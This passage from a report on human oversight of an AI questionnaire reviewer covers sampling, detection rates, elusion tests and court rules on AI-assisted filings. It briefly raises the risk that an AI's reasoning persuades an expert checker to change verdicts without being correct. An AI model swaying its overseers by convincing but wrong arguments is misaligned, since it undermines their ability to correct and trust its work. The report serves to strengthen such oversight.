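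Most people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers even without a deadline, so more time doesn't solve the problem. But a quota such as forty clearances in a morning probably makes checking worse, and a manager should consider its effect on errors when deciding whether to set one.

**Making it easy to object.** Beck and colleagues asked half their participants to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through. The effect was small, and overall accuracy hardly changed because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Compliance software often has the same imbalance, since analysts can accept a clearance with one click but must write a justification to overturn it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether an item is wrong and another correct it. In a questionnaire team, the analyst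 could mark a clearance as doubtful with one click and leave the explanation to a colleague.

Who checks the AI's work may matter too. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. A team may therefore catch more errors if the colleague who championed the software doesn't do all the checking.

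### Are a person and an AI together better than either alone?

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Recchia and colleagues, reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone, contrary to what many organisations assume, though this was no longer clear in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The combination tended to lose accuracy when the task was to make a decision and to do better when it was to create something.

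People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it in the wrong places. As AI reviewers improve, letting analysts overrule them may therefore start to reduce accuracy. A team can limit this by letting analysts add flags freely but asking for evidence before they remove one.

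Shaw and Nave's newer results also suggest that the gain from combining people with a chatbot can be small. In their first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were right about 51% of the time, compared with 46% for people alone and about 50% for the chatbot alone. In the group with incentives and feedback, people solved 63% of the puzzles with the chatbot available and 64% without it. They had become good enough at the puzzles that a chatbot with 50% accuracy didn't improve their results, though a better one might have.

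Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model had beaten both the model and people working alone. Much of the gain may have come from people simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer did worse. People seem to have contributed knowledge that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

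Compliance analysts still know some things that aren't in the file. An analyst may remember that the payroll company moved its data centre last spring, or that last year's assessment mentioned an old file server. Even a better model couldn't get these facts from the file. An analyst's time is probably better spent on questions that draw on this knowledge than on rechecking an answer against page 41.

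### What detection rate can a team assume?

The experiments that report how often people rejected an AI's errors give very different rates:

| Experiment | Error | Share of errors that people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Misspelt figure | 82% |
| Beck and colleagues | Figure from the wrong cell | about 77% |
| Warren and colleagues | Wrong verdict, with evidence on the screen | 64% |
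| Shaw and Nave, with incentives and feedback | Wrong answer to a puzzle | 42% |
| Beck and colleagues | Figure that breaks a rule | 31% |
| Shaw and Nave, without them | Wrong answer to a puzzle | 20% |

These figures don't give a single range for questionnaires, because nobody knows whether they are too low or too high overall. None of the people tested were compliance professionals, which probably lowered the figures, but about half of the AI's answers in the tests were wrong, which probably raised them.

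A reasonable working assumption is that people catch 30% to 80% of the errors that the cited passage reveals. Beck and colleagues found the lower rate for errors people need the rules to spot and the higher rate for simple copying errors. Most compliance findings involve some application of rules. The puzzle results are less relevant because participants had no evidence to consult.

The assumption doesn't cover omissions, such as the unencrypted backups on page 63, and none of these experiments tested that kind of error. Suppose 25 of the 75 missed problems are visible in the cited passage and the other 50 only elsewhere in the file. An analyst who checks every citation would then find between 8 and 20 of the 75, or roughly 10% to 27%.

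That split is invented, and a team whose AI reviewer makes mostly visible errors would catch a much larger share. But the example shows why a team can't assume that a detection rate from one kind of checking holds for another. Until a team has measured its own rate, for instance by planting known errors, it should use the low end of the range for visible errors and assume that checking citations catches no omissions.

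## How many AI findings must a person check, and which ones?

A company can estimate how often its AI reviewer misses problems without rereading every answer. Software can list every finding on a batch of questionnaires and draw a random sample. A few hundred findings are enough for a useful estimate, almost regardless of how long the list is. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), a British version of the international standard on audit sampling, likewise says that population size has a negligible effect on sample size.

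But a sample can reveal a problem only if the list it is drawn from includes that problem. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American sampling standard, says that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Likewise, a sample of findings can't reveal a risk that the questionnaire never asked about. If the checker reads only the file, the sample also can't reveal a problem that left no trace there.

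In the example of 10,000 answers, the AI reviewer raised 900 flags and issued 9,100 clearances, of which 75 were wrong. A team that follows up all 900 flags will find that 475 are false, but it won't find the 75 missed problems, because they are all among the clearances. To estimate how many problems the AI missed, a person has to check a random sample of clearances rather than choose those from the suppliers with the tidiest files.

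### The sample size when every checked clearance is right

Suppose a share p of all clearances hides a problem. One randomly chosen clearance is right with a probability of 1 − p, and n of them are all right with a probability of (1 − p)^n. If the miss rate were as high as the tolerable error rate, the team would want a spotless sample to turn up at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

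For a tolerable error rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the team needs to check 59 clearances. For 1%, it gives 298.1, so the team needs to check 299. If it finds no missed problems, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below the tolerable rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a law journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the tolerable rate. The result is 150 items for 2% and 300 for 1%.

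| Tolerable miss rate | Clearances to check, all right | Missed problems still possible among 9,100 | Lowest recall this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 455 | 48% |
| 2% | 149 | 182 | 70% |
| 1% | 299 | 91 | 82% |
| 0.5% | 598 | about 45 | 90% |

The last column assumes that analysts confirm all 425 correct flags.

Auditors test controls in much the same way. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may accept that the true rate is below 5%, but one who finds two or more may not. The standard suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor wants a lot of assurance from the sample. A 5% rate would be far too lenient for this batch of questionnaires, because clearing every answer unread would give a miss rate of exactly 5%. A team has to set its tolerable rate well below the share of answers it expects to have a problem.

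Most samples from this batch would contain missed problems. At the true miss rate of 0.8%, a team that checks 299 clearances will find two or three on average. If it finds two, its best estimate is a miss rate of 0.7%, or about 61 missed problems in the batch. But the upper limit on the miss rate is about 2.1%, or 190 missed problems, so recall could be as low as 425 / (425 + 190) = 69%.

### Why 299 may be too few

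The formula assumes that the checker notices every missed problem in the sample. AS 2315 concedes that an auditor may fail to recognise an error in a document, but adds that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. The experiments on checking AI output, in which people rejected between 20% and 82% of the errors, don't support that optimism. If checkers notice a share d of the missed problems, each checked clearance reveals one with a probability of p × d:

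n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d)

For a tolerable error rate of 1%, the required sample rises from 299 findings to 427 if the human checker catches 70% of errors, and to 998 if the checker catches 30%.

Errors also tend to cluster by supplier, because one misread document can affect many answers. This matters when a team samples only some of its suppliers, which is tempting, because a checker who has just read a 90-page report can check six answers against it almost as quickly as one. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

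design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per supplier, and ρ (rho) measures how much errors cluster, from 0 if they are spread at random to 1 if each supplier's clearances are either all right or all wrong. Suppose a company with several hundred suppliers picks fifty at random and checks six clearances from each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. The 300 answers then give as much information as 200 unrelated ones, so the team needs about 450 instead of 299. It should get the extra answers from 25 more suppliers. If it instead took nine answers from each of the original fifty, the design effect would rise to 1.8, and the 450 answers would give only as much information as 250 unrelated ones.

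Although the 10,000 answers come from fifty suppliers, a random sample from the full list needs no such correction if the team draws conclusions only about that batch. The correction does apply if the team uses the result to decide how far to rely on findings about the next fifty suppliers. Nobody seems to have published a value of ρ for questionnaire findings, so a team has to estimate it from its own results.

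A larger sample doesn't help if it all comes from the wrong period. Checking a thousand of the AI's clearances from March provides no direct evidence about its April clearances if the vendor replaced the model on 1 April. AS 2315 advises auditors to use a method that can select items from the entire period under audit. A questionnaire team can do this by drawing part of its sample every month.

### What elusion tests overlook

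Lawyers who have to hand over relevant documents to the other side have a similar problem. They let software sort a large collection, then draw a random sample from the documents it marked as irrelevant and count the relevant ones. This is called an elusion test. The share of the sample that is relevant, the elusion rate, corresponds to the miss rate among clearances.

A review can have a low elusion rate but mediocre recall. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and lawyers find 10 relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 discarded documents. The elusion rate is only 0.67%, but recall is about 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 83%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software, but their arithmetic is standard.

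A narrower interval requires a large sample. On cautious assumptions, a random sample should contain about 385 relevant documents to estimate recall to within 5 percentage points. If 5% of questionnaire answers have a problem, a sample would need about 7,700 answers to include 385 problems. For most teams, setting an upper limit on the miss rate makes more sense than trying to measure recall precisely.

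An elusion test also misses errors that people make when they review the documents the software didn't discard. A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave shows how much this can matter. *Results Are In*, by the firm's lawyer Keeling on Relativity's website, explains that the firm deliberately chose a difficult collection of about 45,000 documents. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that one review used Relativity's generative AI tool, and the other used 24 people working with its older learning software. The human team's elusion test found nothing relevant among the discards, which implied a recall of 100%. But when an expert read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier verdicts, the team's recall was 64%, against 88% for the AI tool. Reviewers had read the relevant documents the team missed and marked them as not relevant, so the elusion test didn't cover them.

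The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the 64% could easily be ten points too high or too low, but it would still be far below 100%.

Some US courts no longer accept an elusion test alone. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written by the consultant Douglas Forrest for ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes rulings in lawsuits over sexual assaults linked to Uber and over insulin prices. In both, the judge required samples from three groups of documents: those reviewers had marked relevant, those they had marked not relevant and those nobody had read. Forrest has advised plaintiffs in both cases, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his invented example shows how an elusion sample alone can overstate recall. It gives an estimate of 76%, compared with 37% from samples of all three groups.

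In questionnaire review, the flags that analysts dismiss correspond to the documents that reviewers wrongly mark as not relevant. Suppose analysts dismiss all 475 false flags and mistakenly dismiss 85 of the 425 correct ones. The company then loses those 85 problems in addition to the 75 that the AI reviewer missed, and recall for the whole process falls from 85% to 68%. A sample of clearances would never show the mistaken dismissals. But 85 of the 560 dismissals are wrong, so a random sample of 20 for a second review has a 96% chance of including at least one mistake.

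### Setting up the check

Before drawing a sample, the team should set aside the answers that are too important to check only by sampling. Under AS 2315, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, and these items aren't part of the sampled population. Suppose ten questions in each questionnaire are critical, including the one about backups, and the AI reviewer cleared 450 of the 500 answers to them. A person checks all 450, which leaves 8,650 clearances to sample.

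The team can then sample more heavily where the AI reviewer's confidence is low. In the earlier example, 500 of the 9,100 clearances had a confidence below 80%, 1,600 were between 80% and 95%, and 7,000 were above 95%. Suppose the team checks 100 from each group and finds seven, one and no missed problems. It has to scale up each group separately:

estimated missed problems = 500 × 7% + 1,600 × 1% + 7,000 × 0% = 51

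If the team pooled its 300 checks, which found eight missed problems, and applied that rate to all 9,100 clearances, it would estimate 243 missed problems. The FRC's sampling standard lets auditors project a sample's results only to the group it came from.

The confident group needs checking too. If the team checks 100 of those 7,000 clearances and finds no missed problems, the miss rate could still be about 3%, or some 200 missed problems. The usual statistical formula for dividing a sample would put about 55 of the 300 checks in the least confident group, 66 in the middle one and 179 in the most confident. Low-confidence clearances would still be four times as likely to get a check. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to individual items. Its method collects human labels in proportion to the uncertainty that remains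 after the AI's predictions, then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

Checkers should judge each answer from the file without seeing the AI's finding. The team should also mix in some flags, including dismissed ones, so that checkers don't know that the whole sample consists of clearances. Forrest lists that knowledge as a source of bias, and hiding the verdict doesn't remove it. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which checkers see the earlier verdict wherever it differs from their own. They may then change their minds, and the team logs every change.

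That second pass can correct a checker's mistake, but it can also lead the checker to abandon a correct verdict. In the Redgrave study, the expert saw the AI's reasoning on 151 close calls and changed 16 of them, ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron points out that nobody above the expert judged whether the AI was right or merely convincing. The study also didn't test whether the AI could persuade the expert to change a "relevant" verdict. A questionnaire team could give the disagreements to a second person, who sees both verdicts without knowing which is the AI's.

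Someone outside the checking team can measure the human detection rate by planting clearances known to be wrong. They might use problems from past reviews or add a note about unencrypted backups to page 63 of a copied SOC 2 report. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a clearance that overlooks that note. If checkers catch 28 of 40, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. A cautious team would use the lower figure and check 544 clearances instead of 427. It should also spread the planted errors over several months, because putting all 40 in one sample would make errors much more common than usual and therefore easier to catch.

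The team also needs to decide in advance what result is good enough. Allowing no missed problems at all is a harsh rule. The AI reviewer in the example has a miss rate of 0.8%, which is within a tolerable rate of 1%, but it would pass a test of 299 clearances only 8% of the time. Each of the tests below has the same 5% chance of passing an AI reviewer with a miss rate of 1%:

| Clearances checked | Missed problems allowed | Chance of passing if the miss rate is 0.2% | Chance of passing if it is 0.8% |
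|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 8% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 10% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 11% |

A larger sample makes a very good AI reviewer less likely to fail through bad luck. A reviewer that is barely good enough will usually fail all three tests, so a team that expects a miss rate near its limit needs a much larger sample or a different limit.

The team must set the sample size and the number of misses it will allow before anyone sees the results. Suppose it checks 299 clearances, finds one missed problem, and only then decides to check 174 more and allow one miss in total. This gives the AI reviewer a second chance to pass, so a reviewer with a 1% miss rate would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. The team should also decide in advance how to count answers that the checker can't judge, for example because an attachment is missing. Under AS 2315, auditors should ordinarily count such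 items as deviations.

If the AI reviewer fails, the team may be able to start by rereading only some of the answers. The FRC's standard suggests looking for a feature that the errors share and extending the work to every item that has it. If both missed problems concern backups, a person should read all the answers about backups. The team can't dismiss an awkward result as a fluke. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the standard, defines an anomaly as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the population, and the FRC's text requires auditors to have a high degree of certainty before they treat an error as one. Ahmadia and colleagues advise repeating the validation after any repair.

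### Can the AI's own verdicts stretch a small sample?

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' work also have many AI verdicts and few human ones. Counting only the AI verdicts is risky. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tried this in several real applications, and the confidence interval missed the true value each time.

One correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Besides recall, it uses specificity, the share of sound answers that the AI reviewer rightly clears:

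true share of problems = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the 10,000 answers, this gives (9% + 95% − 100%) / (85% + 95% − 100%) = 4% / 80% = 5%, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the team had measured 93% instead of 95%, it would have estimated about 260 problems instead of 500. An error of two percentage points is quite likely when the team measures specificity on 300 sound answers.

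Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add confidence intervals to this correction. In one example, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, which would be too wide for problems that affect 5% of answers. They also calculate when a team would do better to use the human labels alone. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, this was true for all seven AI judges they tested, though Claude Opus 4.6 was almost worth using. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was worth using.

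*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, applies this correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether two items from different reviews were similar, for 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with human labels, it correctly identified 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones. To account for clustering within papers, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers instead of single pairs and measured how much the estimate varied. A questionnaire team could resample whole suppliers in the same way.

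Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, starts with the share of answers the AI flagged in the whole batch and corrects it by the average difference between human and AI verdicts in the sample. If the AI flagged 27 answers in a sample of 300 and people found problems in only 15, the correction is (15 − 27) / 300, or −4 percentage points. If the AI flagged 9% of the whole batch, the estimated share of answers with problems is then 5%.

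*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by weighting the AI's verdicts by how informative they are. It reports that the tuned method is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the AI's verdicts are biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the untuned method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

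With the formulas from Chen and colleagues, we can roughly compare the methods on the 10,000 answers. The true number of problems is 500, and the table shows by how much an estimate would typically miss it:

| What the team does | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Checks 300 random answers and ignores the AI | 126 |
| Uses the same 300 for the Rogan-Gladen correction | 164 |
| Uses the same 300 for untuned prediction-powered inference | 133 |
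| Uses the same 300 for the tuned version | 100 |
| Follows up all 900 flags and checks 300 random clearances | 48 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the AI, because problems are rare and false flags are common. The tuned method makes 300 human checks as useful as about 480. The simplest design is by far the most precise. It requires a person to read 1,200 answers instead of 300, but analysts normally follow up the flags anyway, so most questionnaire teams can do without the statistical corrections for a single batch. The corrections are more useful to a vendor or a large company that wants to compare many batches and doesn't have people following up every flag.

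### Testing again after a change

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased when the share of problems changes, as long as the AI's recall and specificity stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. This seems to save work, because a team could measure recall and specificity once and reuse them for every new batch.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a judge's error rates stay the same when a different model writes the answers. Two AI judges graded exam answers written by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's, but on biology it scored 0.18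 and 0.53. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to the other's could even make the better model appear, with high confidence, to be the worse one.

Error rates that a team measured on answers written by employees may not hold once suppliers switch to drafting software. Ahmadia and colleagues say that a team may need to validate the tool again if the prompt changes, the vendor updates the model or the documents change substantially. A buyer should therefore require the vendor to announce model updates, which the buyer might otherwise miss.

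A team can save some effort by keeping its checked answers and running the new model on them. This quickly shows whether the new model misses problems that the old one found. The set has to include flags as well as clearances, because the new model may clear answers that the old one flagged. It also has to be kept from whoever writes the prompts, or the results will look too good. The old answers can't show how the model handles new kinds of supplier, so the team still needs a fresh sample.

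Checking 50 random clearances a month is a reasonable way to spread the work. After six months, the team has checked 300, and if none of them is wrong, it can support a 1% limit on the miss rate for the whole period. A single month's sample is too small for that, but it can reveal a sudden failure. If an update raised the miss rate to 5%, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one missed problem. After a known update, the count restarts at zero, and the team should check more clearances until it has a new result.

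### The one answer that matters

Someone responsible for the payroll contract might object that they need to know whether this supplier encrypts its backups, not how accurate the 9,100 clearances are on average. If the team samples 299 of those clearances, there is a 97% chance that nobody checks the supplier's answer about backups.

The objection is right. A clean sample of 299 allows for up to 91 missed problems, and the batch contains only 50 answers about backups, one per supplier. The AI reviewer could have wrongly cleared all 50 and still have a miss rate well below 1%. A sample of 299 would have about a 19% chance of including none of them.

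Checking only a sample of one supplier's clearances hardly helps. Suppliers in the example have an average of 182 clearances each. To be 95% confident that no more than one of the 182 is wrong, a team would have to check 141 and find no errors, and the remaining wrong one could still be the answer about backups.

This is why people have to check the critical answers separately from the sample. The most important of them also need evidence from outside the file. With 450 critical clearances and a sample of 427 from the rest, people would check 877 of the 9,100, or just under 10%. The sample justifies leaving the other 8,223 unread, which gives the team time for the critical answers.

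The team may also have chosen the wrong critical questions. A random sample offers some protection because it includes questions that nobody thought important. If a checker finds a serious problem that the AI missed in an answer about, for example, how a supplier disposes of old laptops, the team should add that question to the critical list and check every supplier's answer to it.

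## How should reliance change with the stakes and the use of a finding?

To decide which answers are critical, a team can compare the cost of checking a clearance with the loss that the check is likely to prevent. Checking pays when

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the clearance hides a problem, d is the human detection rate, L is the loss the company avoids by catching the problem, and c is the cost of the check. In the example of 10,000 answers, about 0.8% of the clearances are wrong. Suppose a checker catches 70% of the wrong ones and each check costs $20 of an analyst's time:

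L > $20 / (0.008 × 0.7) ≈ $3,600

The team should then check any clearance where catching a problem would save more than about $3,600. It can leave the others unread, except for the random sample used to keep the 0.8% estimate up to date.

L is usually much smaller than the cost of a disaster, because most suppliers with unencrypted backups never lose them. L also depends on what the company does next. If it would sign the contract anyway and the supplier wouldn't fix the backups, finding the problem saves nothing.

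### A payroll processor and a stationery supplier

The table uses invented figures to compare the same cleared answer about backups at two suppliers. It assumes that each supplier encrypts its backups once the customer finds out that they are unencrypted.

| | Payroll processor | Stationery supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a leak | $2,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of a leak if the backups are unencrypted | 2% | 2% |
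| Loss avoided by catching the problem (L) | $40,000 | $100 |
| Expected saving from one check | $224 | $0.56 |

A $20 check is clearly worthwhile for the payroll processor. For the stationery supplier, it wouldn't be worth the money even if a quarter of such clearances were wrong. But the stakes depend on the question as well as the supplier. If the stationery supplier has a login to the company's purchasing system, its answer about passwords may matter much more than its answer about backups.

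A detection rate of 70% is optimistic for a $20 check. If the analyst only opens the cited page and catches 20% of the missed problems, the check saves an expected $64 on the payroll answer, a net gain of $44. Rereading the 90-page SOC 2 report and the other attachments might cost $150 and catch 70%. That would save $224, a net gain of $74, so rereading is better. If L were $20,000, rereading would cost more than it saved, and opening the cited page would be better.

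A low detection rate makes each check less valuable. When a lot is at stake, that is a reason to look for a better check, such as a specialist's test of the backups, rather than to check less.

If the team has tested the AI's stated confidence, the threshold also varies with it. In the earlier example, 7% of clearances below 80% confidence were wrong, compared with 0.36% of those above 95%. A $20 check is worth making when a wrong clearance would cost more than about $400 in the first group, or about $8,000 in the second. For flags, the threshold is only about $60 because 47% of them are right, so it is rarely worth dismissing one unread.

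*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites models in which people's reliance depends on how accurate they think the AI is, how accurate they think they are themselves, and what is at stake. The cost rule uses similar factors but needs measured values rather than impressions. An analyst who believes that the AI reviewer never makes mistakes has in effect set q to zero and will never find a check worthwhile.

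### Where the rule fails

Some losses can't sensibly be given a price. Payroll records contain home addresses, so a leak could put an employee in danger from a violent former partner while costing the company almost nothing. A company that counts only its own losses would check too little. For answers about protecting such data, or about forced labour, it makes more sense to have a person read every one.

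The rule also treats a 2% chance of losing $2 million the same as a certain loss of $40,000. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $2 million should spend more than $40,000 to avoid that risk. Mistakes repeated across suppliers create a similar risk. If twenty suppliers attach the same document from a cloud provider and the AI reviewer misreads it, the company could suffer twenty losses at once.

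A company also cannot use the rule to excuse itself from a legal duty. A lawyer who has to certify that they reviewed a court filing must review it, even if the review costs more than the expected loss. Penalties do make checking more worthwhile. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because courts have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it. But a company must obey the law even when the likely fine is less than the cost of compliance.

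### What to know before each of the four uses

**Sorting the queue.** The team needs to know whether real problems tend to end up near the top. An AI reviewer that is too lenient to be trusted to clear answers may still rank them well enough to sort the queue. If the team runs out of time before reaching the end, the unread answers belong under the fourth use.

When the AI reviewer reads after a person, the team needs to know what share of its new flags are right. Suppose a person has found 350 of the 500 problems, and the AI reviewer flags 85% of the other 150 but also flags 475 sound answers. About 21% of its new flags are right, so following one up for $20 pays if the loss exceeds about $135. The team should also compare how many problems analysts found before and after it introduced the software, because people may read less carefully if they know an AI will read after them.

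When a person checks the AI's first reading, the team needs to know what share of the AI's clearances are wrong and what share of those mistakes analysts catch when working at their normal speed. It should measure the catch rate separately for errors that the cited page reveals and for omissions. If analysts catch 20% of the 75 missed problems, the other 60 get through with a person's signature. The team should decide whether it can accept those 60 before it counts the signature as a safeguard.

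**When no person reads the answer before clearance**, the human detection rate is zero, so the expected loss depends only on q and L. The team needs an upper limit on the miss rate for this kind of question with the current version of the model, and an estimate of what each missed problem would cost. With a limit of 1%, the expected loss per clearance is at most $1 for the stationery supplier's backups but up to $400 for the payroll processor's. A later step that would expose mistakes also helps. In the FRC's hypothetical example, an audit firm lets a tool classify contracts without a person rereading each one, partly because auditors test some of the contracts afterwards.

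### New York's courts require care without error rates

Few organisations have figures for q and d, a problem lawyers have already faced. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses ten rules, reports and sets of guidance on AI in New York's courts. Since June 2026, judges there have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI for a court filing to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases or statutes. A signature certifies the review, and the court may impose sanctions if the review didn't happen. Users must also understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations".

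How much review is enough depends on how often the tool fails, how much harm the failures do, and how likely someone is to notice in time. These correspond closely to q, L and d. Williams found that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, but don't grade the harm or measure how easily people catch errors. The state's bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

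Williams argues that institutions substitute procedure for this evidence. They require written policies, training, pilot projects and human review, or recommend experts who have no body of evidence to draw on. The guidance tells legal aid organisations, which have little money for research, to establish their own error rates. At least one judge improvised reliability experiments during a case.

Such a procedure can fail, as it did in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi. A lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The threat of sanctions hasn't stopped such filings either. Williams cites a database that now lists more than 2,200 incidents of AI hallucination in court cases.

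Williams studied documents from one state and didn't measure whether courts with stricter procedures receive fewer invented citations, so the study can't show that the procedures are useless. But the criticism applies to any supplier risk policy that requires an analyst to review the AI's findings but gives no detection rate. New York's court system approves AI tools for its staff, but according to Williams, approval means that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. A company whose IT department has approved an AI reviewer may also know little about its accuracy.

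A questionnaire team can measure error rates for itself more easily than a lawyer can, because it receives thousands of similar findings that it can sample, whereas each legal brief is a separate piece of writing.

The American Bar Association (ABA) had already taken a more flexible approach in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less if prior experience with the tool provides "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". Mississippi's bar has adopted the same wording.

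Experience can be much weaker evidence than a test, though. Suppose an analyst has used an AI reviewer forty times and never noticed a mistake. Even if the analyst would have noticed every mistake, the error rate could still be about 7%. People also rarely notice omissions unless they look for them. Williams adds that a lawyer may have good experience with a tool on short documents, then use it on a large set of long ones, where it may fail.

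### Must a person read everything?

An article in the National Law Review calls the ABA's guidance on reduced checking "wrong". On this view, a professional who signs a piece of work owes the client or the court their own judgement, however good the tool's record is. In supplier risk, this would mean a person reads every answer and the evidence for it.

The best argument for this position is that a person who checks only the AI reviewer's output won't see what it omitted. Waiting for better models may not be enough. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT and found that the rate of invented legal citations did not consistently fall.

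The main difficulty is the time it takes to check the AI's work. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI is matched by a greater need to verify its output by hand, so its net value is often negligible. Apte's estimates for supplier assessments illustrate how this might happen. AI saves eight to twelve hours in total, including two to four on reading documents. If a person has to reread the documents, those two to four hours are lost. If the person also has to redo the risk analysis, only the two hours saved on writing the report remain.

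Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the paradox is an argument without new measurements behind it. It also argues that lawyers adopt AI for the parts of a case where it helps, and that failing at legal research doesn't make AI useless elsewhere. Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Law Journal Newsletters (2026) ties verification to the stakes, with light checks for minor tasks and heavy checks for core legal work.

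The paradox seems most convincing when checking means repeating the work, as with omissions in a long report. It is much less convincing for a certificate's expiry date, which a person can check in seconds.

Checking all 9,100 clearances at $20 each would cost $182,000 and, at a detection rate of 70%, would find only about 52 of the 75 missed problems. That is roughly $3,500 for each problem found, which is cheap for a question about backups at a payroll processor, but most questions on a typical form have lower stakes.

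### Can an AI reviewer earn reliance?

A second view, which Opinion 512 partly supports, is that people can rely on a tool that has done well in tests as long as regular samples continue to confirm the result. The strongest evidence comes from litigation, where US courts have accepted software-assisted document review for over a decade on the basis of labelled samples.

Williams gives three reasons why measurement works there but not for most legal writing by AI. The software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, so a measured rate shows whether the standard is met.

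Questionnaire review meets these conditions only in part. A batch has a fixed number of findings, each a flag or a clearance. People can check a sample against the file, though checking it against the suppliers' systems takes far more work. An error rate is a suitable standard for visitor logs at fifty suppliers but a poor one for the backups at the payroll company, where a single mistake may be unacceptable. An AI reviewer's summary of a whole supplier is closer to a legal brief, because it has no simple right answer to count. A team that has tested the findings shouldn't assume that it has also tested the summary.

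This approach is far cheaper than reading everything. The 877 checks in the earlier example, which cover the critical clearances and a sample of the rest, would cost about $17,500. The main difficulty with this approach is that the evidence goes out of date. Williams notes that a model's performance can change even when its version name stays the same, so a team may not be able to rely on a vendor's announcements alone to know when to test again.

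### Should people step aside if the AI does better alone?

The third position is that human review should end wherever the AI measurably does better without it. Hardly anyone seems to defend this openly for compliance work, although products that clear low-risk assessments automatically come close to it. A supporter would say that even a review that looks responsible protects nobody if it makes the results worse.

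Some evidence supports this. People who worked with an AI that outperformed them usually did worse than the AI alone, and the AI tool in the Redgrave study had higher recall than the human team. If analysts overrule correct flags more often than they catch missed problems, removing the analysts would improve the result.

But nobody has published such a comparison for questionnaires, and software that checks other software is still far from dependable in related tasks. The best model in *Who Checks the Citations?* scored 68.8% on F1, which combines precision and recall. According to Williams, the system that found the most errors caught 83% of them but also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Citations that misrepresent what a real case says were the hardest to detect. A supplier makes a similar error when it cites a genuine report for something the report doesn't show.

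*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even an AI that checked its own output perfectly would establish only that the output was correct, and that high-stakes work also needs someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for using it. This is a good argument for making a person responsible for every automatic clearance, but a weaker one for having a person read each one, since a factory manager can answer for products that nobody inspected individually.

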